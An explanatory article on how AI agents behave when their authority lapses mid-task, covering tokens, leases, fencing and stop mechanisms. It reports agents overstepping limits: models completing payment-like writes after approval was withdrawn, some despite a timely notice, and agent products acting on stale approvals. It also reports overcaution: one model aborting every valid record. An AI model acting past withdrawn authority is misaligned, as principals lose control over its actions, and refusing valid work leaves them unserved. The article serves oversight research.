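# Safe behavior of AI agents when authorization lapses mid-task

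## What does it mean for an agent's authorization to lapse in the middle of a task?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions on other systems, such as sending requests to a bank, running commands on a server or steering a machine. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Its principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that gives it authority, meaning permission to act. (Security engineers use "principal" more loosely, for any identity that can log in to a system. Google Cloud's documentation, for example, includes the kind of account that a program runs under.) An agent's authorization lapses mid-task when its permission to act ends before the task does.

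A bank's computer cannot inspect a principal's wishes, so it relies on a credential, such as a token, key or certificate, as evidence of authority. A common kind is the access token, a string of characters that a program attaches to each request. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2021), a draft internet standard, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service a password, the user logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and this server issues the printing service its own token. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which Google defines as the set of resources and operations that the token permits. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for their use, defines as tokens that work the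 same way for anyone who possesses them. The service therefore checks the token, but not who holds it or whether the principal still wants the work done.

### Authority, ability and contact

Normally, an agent has permission to act, has working credentials and connections, and can reach its principal. Any one of these can fail even if the other two don't.

Suppose a finance director dismisses a payments agent at noon, and the agent's token, issued at 11:45, is valid until 12:45. Unless the bank learns of the dismissal, the agent can keep making payments until the token expires, even though it no longer has the authority to. Microsoft describes the lifetime of its access tokens as a trade-off, because a longer lifetime lets a program fetch new tokens less often but also lets it keep access for longer after someone disables the user's account. By contrast, the tokens Google issues to users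 typically stop working within seconds of being revoked, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023).

The reverse mismatch, in which a token expires while the authority behind it remains, is more familiar to programmers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes a reader's script that failed with the error "401 Unauthorized" after gathering data from a Microsoft service for about an hour. The script's token had expired, but nobody had withdrawn its permission. Many programs avoid this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. Refresh tokens can also stop working, sometimes for reasons unrelated to anyone's intentions. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) lists four reasons for Google's: the user revokes the program's access, the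 token goes unused for six months, the user changes a password while the token covers Gmail, or the account exceeds its maximum number of live tokens. Only the first is a decision about the program, so a token that stops working is not in itself a lapse in authorization.

Contact with the principal is separate from both authority and ability. A principal who is asleep or on a plane has not withdrawn authorization, and much delegated work happens while the principal is unreachable. An agent can also lose its authority while in full contact, as when the principal messages it to cancel the task. Contact matters because the agent needs it to learn of a revocation or to request new permission. The hardest case is an agent that has lost both authority and contact but can still act. The principal has cancelled the task, but the notice cannot get through and all the agent's access tokens still work.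 To the agent, this looks the same as an ordinary period when the principal sends no messages.

### How authority ends, and what reaches the agent

Expiry is a lapse at a time fixed in advance, as when a contractor's mandate ends on Friday or a change window closes at 4 a.m. It is the only kind of lapse an agent can foresee, if someone has told it the time. Tokens usually come with an expiry time, and the sample response in Jones and Hardt's standard gives a lifetime of 3,600 seconds. Even a known deadline needs a margin, because time passes between checking a token and using it. Google's programming library for its storage service subtracts 300 seconds from a token's expiry time, so that a program doesn't check a token one second before it expires and use it one second after.

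Revocation is a lapse that happens because someone withdraws the authorization. The agent may receive a notice that gives a reason, or only a refusal the next time it sends a request. If neither the agent nor the service has been notified, the agent gets no sign of the revocation.

A revocation can also be partial. A principal may let an agent keep reading invoices but no longer pay them, or a manager may withdraw approval for one deployment. If the token reflects the narrower permission, Jones and Hardt's standard provides a separate error, "insufficient_scope", with status code 403, and the service may name the scope the request needed. This reply is fairly informative, but an agent that never had the permission would get the same one. If the approval existed only in an email thread or a ticket, no service checks it, and the agent's requests keep succeeding.

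A heartbeat failure ends an agent's authority only if a rule says it does. A heartbeat is a signal repeated at fixed intervals, and the rule might end the agent's authority when, say, three in a row fail to arrive. A lease is similar, but it ends authority after a set time unless someone renews it. In both cases the agent can work out from its own clock that its authority has ended, although nobody may have wanted it to end. If the limit is short, even a brief network fault can end the agent's authority, while a longer limit lets the agent keep working for longer after its controller has really gone.

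Last, the principal may die, dissolve or walk away, leaving nobody to send a notice. The agent's questions go unanswered, while its tokens may renew automatically and a forgotten server may keep sending heartbeats for months after the company behind it has stopped trading. Death and dissolution raise the legal question of whether the authority survives. A principal who has merely lost interest has not ended the authority, unless a rule makes it depend on the principal's replies.

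### What an error or a silence can tell

An agent choosing its next step cannot tell from the standard error code alone which of these has happened. Under Jones and Hardt's rules, a service answers a bad token with the status code 401 and the code "invalid_token", which covers a token that is "expired, revoked, malformed, or invalid for other reasons". The service may, but need not, add a description in words, such as that the token expired. The standard also permits the program to request a new token and try again, which is sensible if the token has expired but less so if the principal has revoked it.

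*Credential Expiry Mid-Session*, part of CLI Agent Spec, a specification for command-line tools that agents use, describes an agent that starts a deployment under a role whose credentials last 15 minutes. The tool accepts the job, but when the agent checks its status after 16 minutes, it receives "Access denied". The credentials may have expired, the agent may never have had permission to view jobs, or the job may not exist. An agent that guesses wrongly may keep retrying a request that will never be allowed, or abandon a deployment that it could have continued by refreshing its credentials. The specification recommends that tools return a distinct error code for expired credentials, along with the time of expiry and the command that renews them. If a tool provides none of this, the specification advises treating every 401 and 403 as final.

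Better error codes would remove much of the confusion, but they describe the credential rather than the agent's authority. A successful refresh shows that the authorization server still issues tokens to the agent, which is good evidence of continuing authority only if revocations are recorded on that server. The finance director dismissed the agent by email without updating the server, so a refresh could still succeed after the agent's authority had ended.

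An agent can infer even less from silence. Its network or the principal's may be down, a message may be late, or the principal may have switched the system off on purpose. The principal has the same difficulty, because an agent that does not confirm an order to stop may have stopped, or may not have received the order. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn authority can no longer have any effect. Its possible verdicts are yes, no and "indeterminate". The verdict is "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and waiting alone never changes it to yes.

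### Why longer tasks meet more lapses

Access tokens commonly last about an hour. Google Cloud's tokens for service accounts, the accounts that programs use, last one hour by default. Okta, a company that supplies login systems, fixes the lifetime of access tokens from its built-in authorization server at 60 minutes. Microsoft assigns each token a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token. In its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses to extend the lifetime from one hour to eight because, if someone stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the session until the token expired.

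Against this hour stands the growing size of the tasks that agents can do. The most quoted measure is the time horizon of METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. To calculate it, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

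P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the human's time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each agent. The 50% horizon is e^(a/b), the value of t at which the curve crosses one half. In March 2025 it was around 50 minutes for the best models, and it grew about sixfold over the next nine months, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the method's limits. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that model capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

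An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can run, as METR explains on its results page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent will run through 16 one-hour tokens. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, a 16-hour task would take it a little over three hours, which would still require three renewals of a one-hour token. The estimates are also imprecise. In its January note, METR gave one model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that human time was a poor guide to difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, though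 a fairly regular one elsewhere. A 50% chance of success is also far too low for most people to trust an agent with a payment run.

Clock times, where available, are the better comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports simulations on a benchmark of computer-use tasks in which the new model took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75. A 75-minute task outlasts any one-hour token. A 40-minute task started at a random point in the token's life has a two-in-three chance (40/60) of running past its end. Faster models shorten each task, but people may give bigger tasks to more capable models.

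A task's exposure to a lapse depends on the time between its first action and its last, including any waiting. Even an easy task can run for a long time. METR would not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a batch of 100 payments has a very short time horizon, because it is one short task done 100 times. But if each payment has to wait for a bank's reply, the batch can run all day under a single approval.

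Automatic renewal hides most token expiries, as the Ministry of Justice recommends. But the authorization server can refuse any renewal, and a longer run leaves more time for a manager to change their mind, an employee to leave or a budget to close. If revocations arrive at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e^(−rT). When rT is small, this is close to rT, so doubling the running time roughly doubles the risk.

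### Three cases and five responses

Three invented cases illustrate the choices. In the first, an agent is paying 100 suppliers. Its authority ends after it sends payment 60 but before the bank replies, so 59 payments are confirmed, 40 are unsent, and payment 60 is in doubt, which means the agent does not know the outcome and cannot resolve it alone. In the second, an agent is installing new software on 100 servers, and its authority ends halfway through server 41. In the third, a drone loses its control link in flight. Operators normally program a response to this before take-off.

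An agent in any of these situations can stop immediately, hold, finish, undo what it has done, or move to a safe state, where the task can be left unattended without harm increasing.

| Response | 100 payments | 100 servers | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dead | Send nothing more and leave payment 60 unresolved | Leave server 41 half-installed | Cut the motors and fall |
| Hold | Keep the 40 unsent payments ready and wait for word | Pause, keep server 41 out of use, and wait | Hover or circle while the battery lasts |
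| Finish | Send the other 40 | Install on servers 41 to 100 | Fly the mission as planned |
| Undo | Ask for the money back | Restore the old software on servers 1 to 41 | Return to the launch point |
| Move to a safe state | Find out what happened to payment 60, then hand a person the list of paid and unpaid suppliers | Complete or restore server 41 only, if the two versions can run side by side | Land at the nearest clear site |

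The same response can be harmless in one column and disastrous in another. Holding delays payment to the suppliers and drains the drone's battery, so hovering is safe for only some minutes. Stopping dead is nearly harmless for the payments, apart from number 60, but is the worst thing the drone could do. It is also the only response that requires nothing further from the agent. The others require some action, or at least monitoring, after the authority has ended, and most need a working credential. Restoring 41 servers takes privileged commands, just as installing on them did, and CLI Agent Spec lists among the effects of a dead credential that the agent tries to use it to roll back and fails again.

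## Do an agent's powers end when its authorization does?

An agent's powers often outlast its authorization, and sometimes nobody can tell whether they have ended. An agent works by sending requests to other systems, and each of those systems may continue running part of the task on its own.

Suppose the finance director dismisses the payments agent at noon. By then, the agent has sent the bank a file of 20 payments to make at 3 p.m., reserved €50,000 for a currency purchase, and set up a job that emails suppliers every Monday. It has also asked a second agent to check the suppliers' account numbers and given that agent a token derived from its own. At 12:01 an operator kills the first agent's process. This stops the program that was choosing the next step, but the file, the reservation, the Monday job and the second agent are all on other machines and don't depend on that process.

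At 12:02 the operator revokes the agent's token, so the bank will refuse new requests that carry it. But the bank already checked the token when it accepted the file, and it will make the payments at 3 p.m. unless it checks again at the commit point, the last moment it can withhold them. The reservation stands until someone uses or releases it. The scheduler logs in through its own account. The second agent has a different token, which may keep working until it expires, and that agent may have passed some of its work to a third. Zhu and Wang call all of these "carriers" of authority, and they also list child processes, retry records and webhooks (requests that one service sends to another when an event occurs). The operator has to find and stop each carrier separately.

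### How far a revocation reaches

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), internet standard RFC 7009, defines how a program tells an authorization server that it no longer needs a token. The program sends the token to the server's revocation address, and the server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. If the token is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens. This suits a program cleaning up after itself, for example when a user logs out. A principal dismissing an agent cannot count on the agent to send the request, and would normally revoke the token through the authorization server's settings.

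Either way, the change happens on the authorization server, while the bank decides whether to accept the token. Some tokens carry a signature that the bank can verify without contacting anyone. This is fast, but the bank does not learn of a revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation under purely offline checks as "extremely hard or even impossible" and offers two solutions. The bank can ask a central service whether the token is still valid, which slows every transaction a little. Alternatively, all tokens can expire after about five minutes, and a revoked agent cannot renew its token. The paper favors the online check in most cases because network access is now common.

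Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and its holder may issue another five-minute token to a helper at any time. The agent can do this just before its own token expires, and the helper can do the same, so a chain of three tokens can last almost 15 minutes after the principal stops the agent's renewals. A rule that no token may expire later than the one used to issue it would limit the delay to five minutes.

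*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revoking such chains as a largely unsolved problem, because there is no clear way to propagate a revocation immediately through a chain of offline tokens. One partial remedy is the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that services use to notify each other of security events in near real time. Another is to limit a credential by number of operations as well as by time. A fast agent can do a lot in five minutes, but if its token allows only 10 payments, it cannot make more than 10 even when the revocation arrives late.

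### Asking a task to stop

An operator can ask the systems doing the work to cancel it instead of revoking a credential. Both the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which they pass tasks to one another, support this. Zhu and Wang explain that cancellation is cooperative in both protocols. In MCP, it changes the task's recorded state, but the underlying work may take time to stop. The A2A specification guarantees only an attempt to cancel, because no system could guarantee cancellation of work that can no longer be stopped, such as a payment that has left the bank. The caller therefore cannot treat an acknowledgement of the cancellation request as evidence that the work has stopped.

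In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured what happens after a stop in six open-source frameworks for building agents. The main tests involved no AI model. Khan gave each framework a small program whose action wrote to a log when it took effect, then checked whether this happened before or after the stop. In all five Python frameworks, an action running on a separate thread took effect after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. The sixth framework, in JavaScript, had the same fault. Three frameworks also let an action take effect after reporting that it had timed out. Five of the six can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause.

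These are ordinary faults of concurrent software. A framework cannot interrupt a blocked thread or a JavaScript promise (a placeholder for a result still to come), so it stops waiting for the result while the work continues. When Khan wrote the action as a Python coroutine, which a framework can interrupt, cancellation worked in all three frameworks that ran this version. OpenAI's framework avoids one of the faults by not allowing a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows, which delivers cancellations only to tasks that send it heartbeats. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and made no change, while an otherwise identical task without heartbeats kept running and made its change.

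How often the faults occur in practice depends on the task. Real models running in the unmodified frameworks triggered the approval fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and did not trigger it.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) applied a checklist to Crewroom, the author's own desktop harness (the program that carries out a language model's requested actions). Crewroom failed the item requiring a stop to take effect everywhere. It had passed a narrower test, that no new tool or request starts after a stop, but that rule does not end a command that is already running. Joshi assessed only one program, with no second rater, so the result cannot show how common such failures are.

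Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program between the agent and the outside world that must admit every action that would change something. It holds an action until the person decides, and if the person rejects the action, it stays rejected. It admits duplicates of an action only once, which matters because some frameworks rerun a step when they resume. After a cancellation, it rejects whatever the cancelled run sends, because that run's authority has ended. This kind of check is called a fence. A leftover thread may keep running, but it can't change anything beyond the gate.

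On all six frameworks, SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had measured and still let approved actions through. In customer service test episodes for a shop, it added about a millisecond to each write and refused no legitimate ones. Khan also verified a mathematical model of the gate's core and found no difference between the model and the real code in 12 million operations. Connecting the gate to Temporal took about 20 lines of code.

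The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate. An operating system can force network traffic through the gate, but a tool that shares files or memory with another program might bypass it. The gate also cannot recall a request it has already let through.

### Authority that runs out by itself

A revocation or cancellation is a message, and messages can get lost. A lease avoids this problem because the authority ends unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this method for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation might hold a 10-second lease on a file, during which it can use its copy without checking with the server. If someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and if one doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease runs out. A broken connection delays the change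 by at most 10 seconds. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a 10-second lease on an unshared file needed a tenth as many messages as checking before every use.

The holder cannot safely use the whole term, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server, m_prop is a message's travel time, m_proc is the time it takes to send or receive a message, and ε is an allowance for clock error. With a term of 10 seconds, a travel time of 0.1 seconds, a processing time of 0.05 seconds at each end and a clock allowance of 0.5 seconds, the holder should stop after 9.3 seconds.

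Clock errors are dangerous only when the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, because the lease can then end for the server while the holder is still using it. For example, a controller with a fast clock could appoint a second payments agent while the first was still paying. The opposite errors end the lease early for the holder, which requires some extra renewals.

Even with perfect clocks, a program can check its lease, pause, and then act too late. A technical note from Apache Curator, a library for coordinating programs, gives an example. Program A holds a lock, an exclusive right to do something, which it loses if its heartbeats stop for three seconds. A then freezes for 10 seconds while it clears unused memory. The lock passes to program B, and when A wakes up, both programs briefly act as lock holders. The note recommends tuning A so that its pauses stay shorter than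 the time limit. This makes the clash rarer, but a request can also be delayed in the network after A sends it.

A check at the receiving service deals with both cases. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's lock service supports such a check. Each time a lock passes from free to held, its generation number goes up. The holder can attach a "sequencer" containing this number to its requests, and the receiving server should reject any request whose sequencer is out of date. Engineers often call such a number a fencing token. If A has number 33 and B has number 34, a server that has seen 34 rejects A's request, however long ago A sent it. For servers that cannot check sequencers, Chubby offers cruder protection by waiting up to a minute before it lets anyone else take a lock whose holder has failed.

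The simplest kind of fence does not stop a dismissed agent that has no successor. Some servers only compare each number with the highest they have seen. If the finance director dismisses the payments agent without appointing a replacement, no higher number arrives and the old number keeps working. The revocation therefore has to include an instruction to the bank to raise the lowest number it accepts.

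### The longest possible overrun

With heartbeats, an operator can calculate how long an agent might keep acting after its controller stops sending them. The calculation uses the interval between heartbeats (h), the number of missed heartbeats the rule allows (m), the largest clock error (ε), and the duration of the longest operation that cannot be stopped halfway (L).

In the worst case, the controller sends a heartbeat and falls silent immediately afterwards. The next heartbeat is due after h. The rule tolerates m missing heartbeats, so the authority ends only when one more fails to arrive, at (m + 1)h. If the clock that measures this runs behind, the end comes up to ε later. Just before that moment, the agent may begin an operation that takes L to finish. The longest overrun is therefore

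T = (m + 1)h + ε + L

This assumes that each heartbeat carries the time the controller sent it. If the clock starts when the heartbeat arrives, the longest possible delivery delay must be added. The count also begins when the controller stops sending heartbeats, so it excludes any time a manager takes to switch the controller off.

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, three tolerated misses and a clock error of one second, the first two terms come to 41 seconds. The last term can matter much more:

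| Arrangement | (m + 1)h | ε | L | Longest overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that take 2 seconds each | 40 s | 1 s | 2 s | 43 s |
| Installations that take 4 minutes per server | 40 s | 1 s | 240 s | 281 s |
| The same, but tolerating only one missed heartbeat | 20 s | 1 s | 240 s | 261 s |
| The same as the second row, but in steps of 20 seconds | 40 s | 1 s | 20 s | 61 s |
| Installations under a one-hour token with no heartbeat | 3,600 s (token lifetime) | 1 s | 240 s | 3,841 s |

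In the first row, an agent making payments one after another could start about 20 of its 40 unsent payments before anything stopped it. For the installations, a stricter heartbeat rule saves only 20 seconds, while dividing the work into short steps saves 220. Dividing the work helps only if a server can safely be left between steps.

An agent may also be a poor enforcer of this rule on itself, because it may be faulty or following an attacker's instructions. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) has the receiving service enforce it instead. A parent agent signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds. To log in to a service, each of its helpers has to present a recent heartbeat and its own signature on a random number the service has just issued. The service checks the signatures and the heartbeat's age using a stored key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. After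 an operator shuts down the parent, the helpers' logins fail once the last heartbeat is too old, even if the operator can't reach the helpers or the service.

Deochake's limit is the same 41 seconds as above, without L. The check applies to each new login and does not stop an operation already under way or a file of payments the bank has already accepted. In a test without clock error, where the limit was 40 seconds, the last successful login came 39.2 seconds after the shutdown.

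Deochake also killed an agent in charge of five GPT-4o-mini workers. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the tokens' one-hour lifetime. With heartbeat-bound credentials and a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the top agent shut out all the others within 16 seconds. Deochake describes the 40-second limit as a 90-fold improvement, but that is relative to a one-hour token. Relative to a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

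The drawback is that this method depends on accurate clocks and on heartbeats arriving. In Deochake's tests, a service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted logins for 70 seconds, while a fast clock shut agents out early. Lost heartbeats also shut out agents whose authority nobody meant to end, and this happens more often when services shorten the overrun by accepting only newer heartbeats. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of logins when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds.

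Chubby reduces the harm from false lapses with a grace period. A program's session with Chubby is a lease, which each reply from the service normally extends by 12 seconds. The program keeps its own cautious estimate of when the lease ends. If that time passes without a reply, the program cannot determine whether its session has ended, and Burrows calls the session "in jeopardy". The program empties and disables its local copy of Chubby's data and waits up to 45 more seconds. If contact returns in time, the session continues. Otherwise the program treats it as expired. Chubby's software can notify the application at each of these moments, so that the application can pause work while the session is in doubt.

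A payments agent could use the same arrangement. When its lease ran out, it would stop sending payments but keep its list, and it would resume only after a renewal. It could wait through a half-minute network fault without abandoning the batch, and the grace period would not add to the overrun because the agent would send no payments during it.

### Confirming that nothing is left

A fence at the bank does not cover the Monday job or the second agent. Zhu and Wang's protocol is designed to account for every carrier, and they call its goal "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, such as the finance director's instruction to pay 100 suppliers. Quiescence means that this grant can no longer cause any new effect, though other work may continue. For example, if the purchasing department has also authorized the second agent to check account numbers, the agent can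 keep checking them once the system has recorded that it is now acting under that department's authority.

The protocol first permanently records that the grant has ended, so no one can issue new credentials under it. Each service then fences off the old grant and reports on every carrier it holds. A carrier may have finished, moved to other authority, or produced an effect that the service accepted before the fence went up. Finally, a coordinator matches each message that one service sent to another under the grant with a record of what happened to it at the receiving end. Otherwise, a message could be missed if the sender reported having nothing waiting just before sending it and the recipient reported the same just before receiving it.

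The verdict is "Quiescent" only if all the reports are complete and the messages match. It is "Not-Quiescent" if there is evidence of a live carrier, even when other evidence is missing. It is "Indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory and no evidence shows a live carrier. A Quiescent verdict covers only future effects. Recovering money the bank has already paid requires compensation, which is a new action that offsets the old one.

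Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases with simulated services. Five of these compare ways of stopping the same effect. In each, the controller sent a cancellation after a worker had scheduled the effect, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation but submitted the effect anyway. The effect went through in the two cases with cancellation alone and in the one case where the controller had ended the grant but the service had no fence. The service rejected the effect in the two cases with a fence. The fence also worked in one case after a restart, and in another against a process that had started before the grant ended.

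Of the 17 cases, six ended as Quiescent, three as Not-Quiescent and two as Indeterminate. The other six were the two with cancellation alone and four that tested whether the protocol would reject invalid records, such as an unregistered message. All 17 gave the expected results, and a separately written checker confirmed them. The checker also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to test it. This is good evidence that the logic works as designed, but the tests didn't involve a real bank, MCP tool or A2A agent.

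The protocol can never return Quiescent for a task that involves a service that reveals nothing. Suppose a bank has accepted a file of payments and then acknowledged its cancellation, but offers no reliable way to look up the file, no fence, no enforced expiry date, and no independent view of whether it has paid. The bank may have deleted the file, or it may still have it and pay next week. Until then, the operator would observe the same thing in both cases, so any rule that returned Quiescent in the first case would also return it, wrongly, in the second. Zhu and Wang therefore conclude that the only sound verdict is Indeterminate. A principal who may want to withdraw a task and know that it has stopped has to check what each service can reveal before the agent starts to use it.

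## What do current AI agents do when their authority is withdrawn?

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models as part of a proposal for how services should check authority. The three strongest usually kept working when their authority changed silently, but almost always stopped when they received a notice of the change. The experiment controlled what the agents learned and when, which helps separate agents that don't notice a lapse from those that notice and continue anyway. A bank could receive the same payment request from either kind of agent, but the remedies differ. Better information helps an agent that has not noticed, while only a check outside the agent can stop one that disregards what it has been told.

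### Checking authority at the commit point

The finance director may withdraw an approval after the agent has read it but before the payment goes out. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires a complete justification for the exact action at the commit point. For a payment, this could mean that the approval is still valid and covers this amount and recipient, the invoice has not changed since, any required earlier steps are finished, and nobody has cancelled the run that sent the request.

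All the evidence has to belong to a single approval. Suppose the director approved version 7 of an invoice, and a deputy approved version 8 but then withdrew that approval. A bank that checked each item separately would find that the director's approval is still in force and that the deputy's evidence matches the current invoice, and might pay an invoice that nobody currently approves.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, checks that a request has a complete justification before it reaches the service. The approval could still end after this check, so the service repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the payment. Khan's gate rejects anything a cancelled run sends. The service's check also catches an approval withdrawn while the run continues.

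Checking the approval and moving the money in a single step is harder when separate systems hold the approvals and the money. The approval system then issues a reservation, which permits one exact action once and expires after a time τ. If each clock is within ε of a common time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the approval system issues the reservation, or 1.02 seconds for a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds. The reservation stays valid until it expires even if the director withdraws the approval, so, like a lease, it limits how long after the withdrawal the action can happen but doesn't prevent it. In timing tests, the whole process took about 50 milliseconds, and CommitGate added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler check.

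Some agent products have failed to check whether an approval still covered what they were about to do. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after a change that should have ended it. In one of these, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the product ran the new version. In another, a queued action ran even though the operator had since tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection gives no estimate of how common such faults are.

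### With and without a notice

For the main experiment, Santos-Grueiro built 18 tasks that each end in a lasting change on a local service. The agent reads some records, prepares the change and writes it. The system prompt permits the write only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still hold. Partway through, usually when the agent's preparation step returns, the owner withdraws the approval or changes a condition it depended on.

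The agent then gets no signal, a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, or no notice but a status tool it can query at any time. Each task ran with two different changes under each of these three arrangements, and without any change both with and without the status tool, for a total of eight conditions. Each condition ran with and without a protective check at the service, which makes 16 combinations and 1,440 runs across the five models.

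The table counts the unprotected runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs that queried the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
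| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The first column partly reflects the test's design. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the owner withdrew the approval itself or cancelled the agent's branch of the work, and the agent had no tool that could reveal this, so any agent that finished the task acted without authority. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of these without authority, Sonnet nine, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13, while Fable did so in six of the 11 that it answered. The models had the rule in their prompt and could have checked the records, but they often did not reread them before writing.

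A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most. The model queried it after the change in 34 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to two. Sonnet queried it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22. Fable's counts of these two behaviors, 13 and 17, add up to more than its 27 runs, so at least three runs both queried the tool and completed the task without authority, perhaps because the query came after the write.

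The notice column is the closest measure of disregard, but it overstates Qwen's. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared matched pairs of runs, with and without a notice, in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice arrived before any write. With the notice, unauthorized completions fell from 17 to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 29 to zero for Sonnet, from 15 to zero for Fable and from 14 to three for Qwen. Gemma's fell from 32 to eight, out of 32 pairs, so it went ahead in a quarter of them despite receiving the notice in time.

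These zeros come from small samples. For Sonnet's 0 of 36, the 95% confidence interval reaches 10%, which would mean many wrong payments in a large payment run, and the 36 runs cover only 18 synthetic tasks. Fable's figures cover a selected set of tasks, because its provider refused 107 of its 288 runs under a safeguard against cyber misuse that also blocks some harmless security work. The provider refused every run of three tasks and none of six others. The prompt also spelled out the rule, so the study shows how well models apply a rule they have been given. An agent whose instructions never mention withdrawn approvals might respond differently to the same notice.

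Some programs run a paused action without first giving the model a turn to check for changes. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it. During the pause, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts behind the 28 actions that the five models had waiting, and LangChain ran all 28 without checking again or giving the models a turn. With the protective check in place, the service refused all 28.

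### What agents do after a refusal

Most of the models responded sensibly to refusals. In the LangChain test, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet reread the current records after every refusal. They went on to make 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

The service study measured this on a larger scale, with 108 protected runs per model in which the owner changed something. In 66 of them, the owner had withdrawn the authority without a replacement, and the agent could only stop. In the other 42, the agent could legitimately continue by renewing an outdated record, completing an unfinished step or correcting the target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of the 42, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable's provider refused the other 13 runs, so Fable recovered every time it was able to answer. Sonnet never completed a task without authority after a notice, but it also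 missed most of its opportunities to continue with permission.

In a separate test, the model received a record, saw whether the system had flagged it as invalid, and could only commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed four of 215 flagged records, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, citing a recheck that the test did not allow. Gemma and Sonnet committed no flagged records and fewer than half of the valid ones. Qwen committed nearly everything, including 207 of the 215 flagged records. A principal who looked only at how rarely these models acted on invalid authority would rate GPT-5.6 Sol highly, although it did no useful work.

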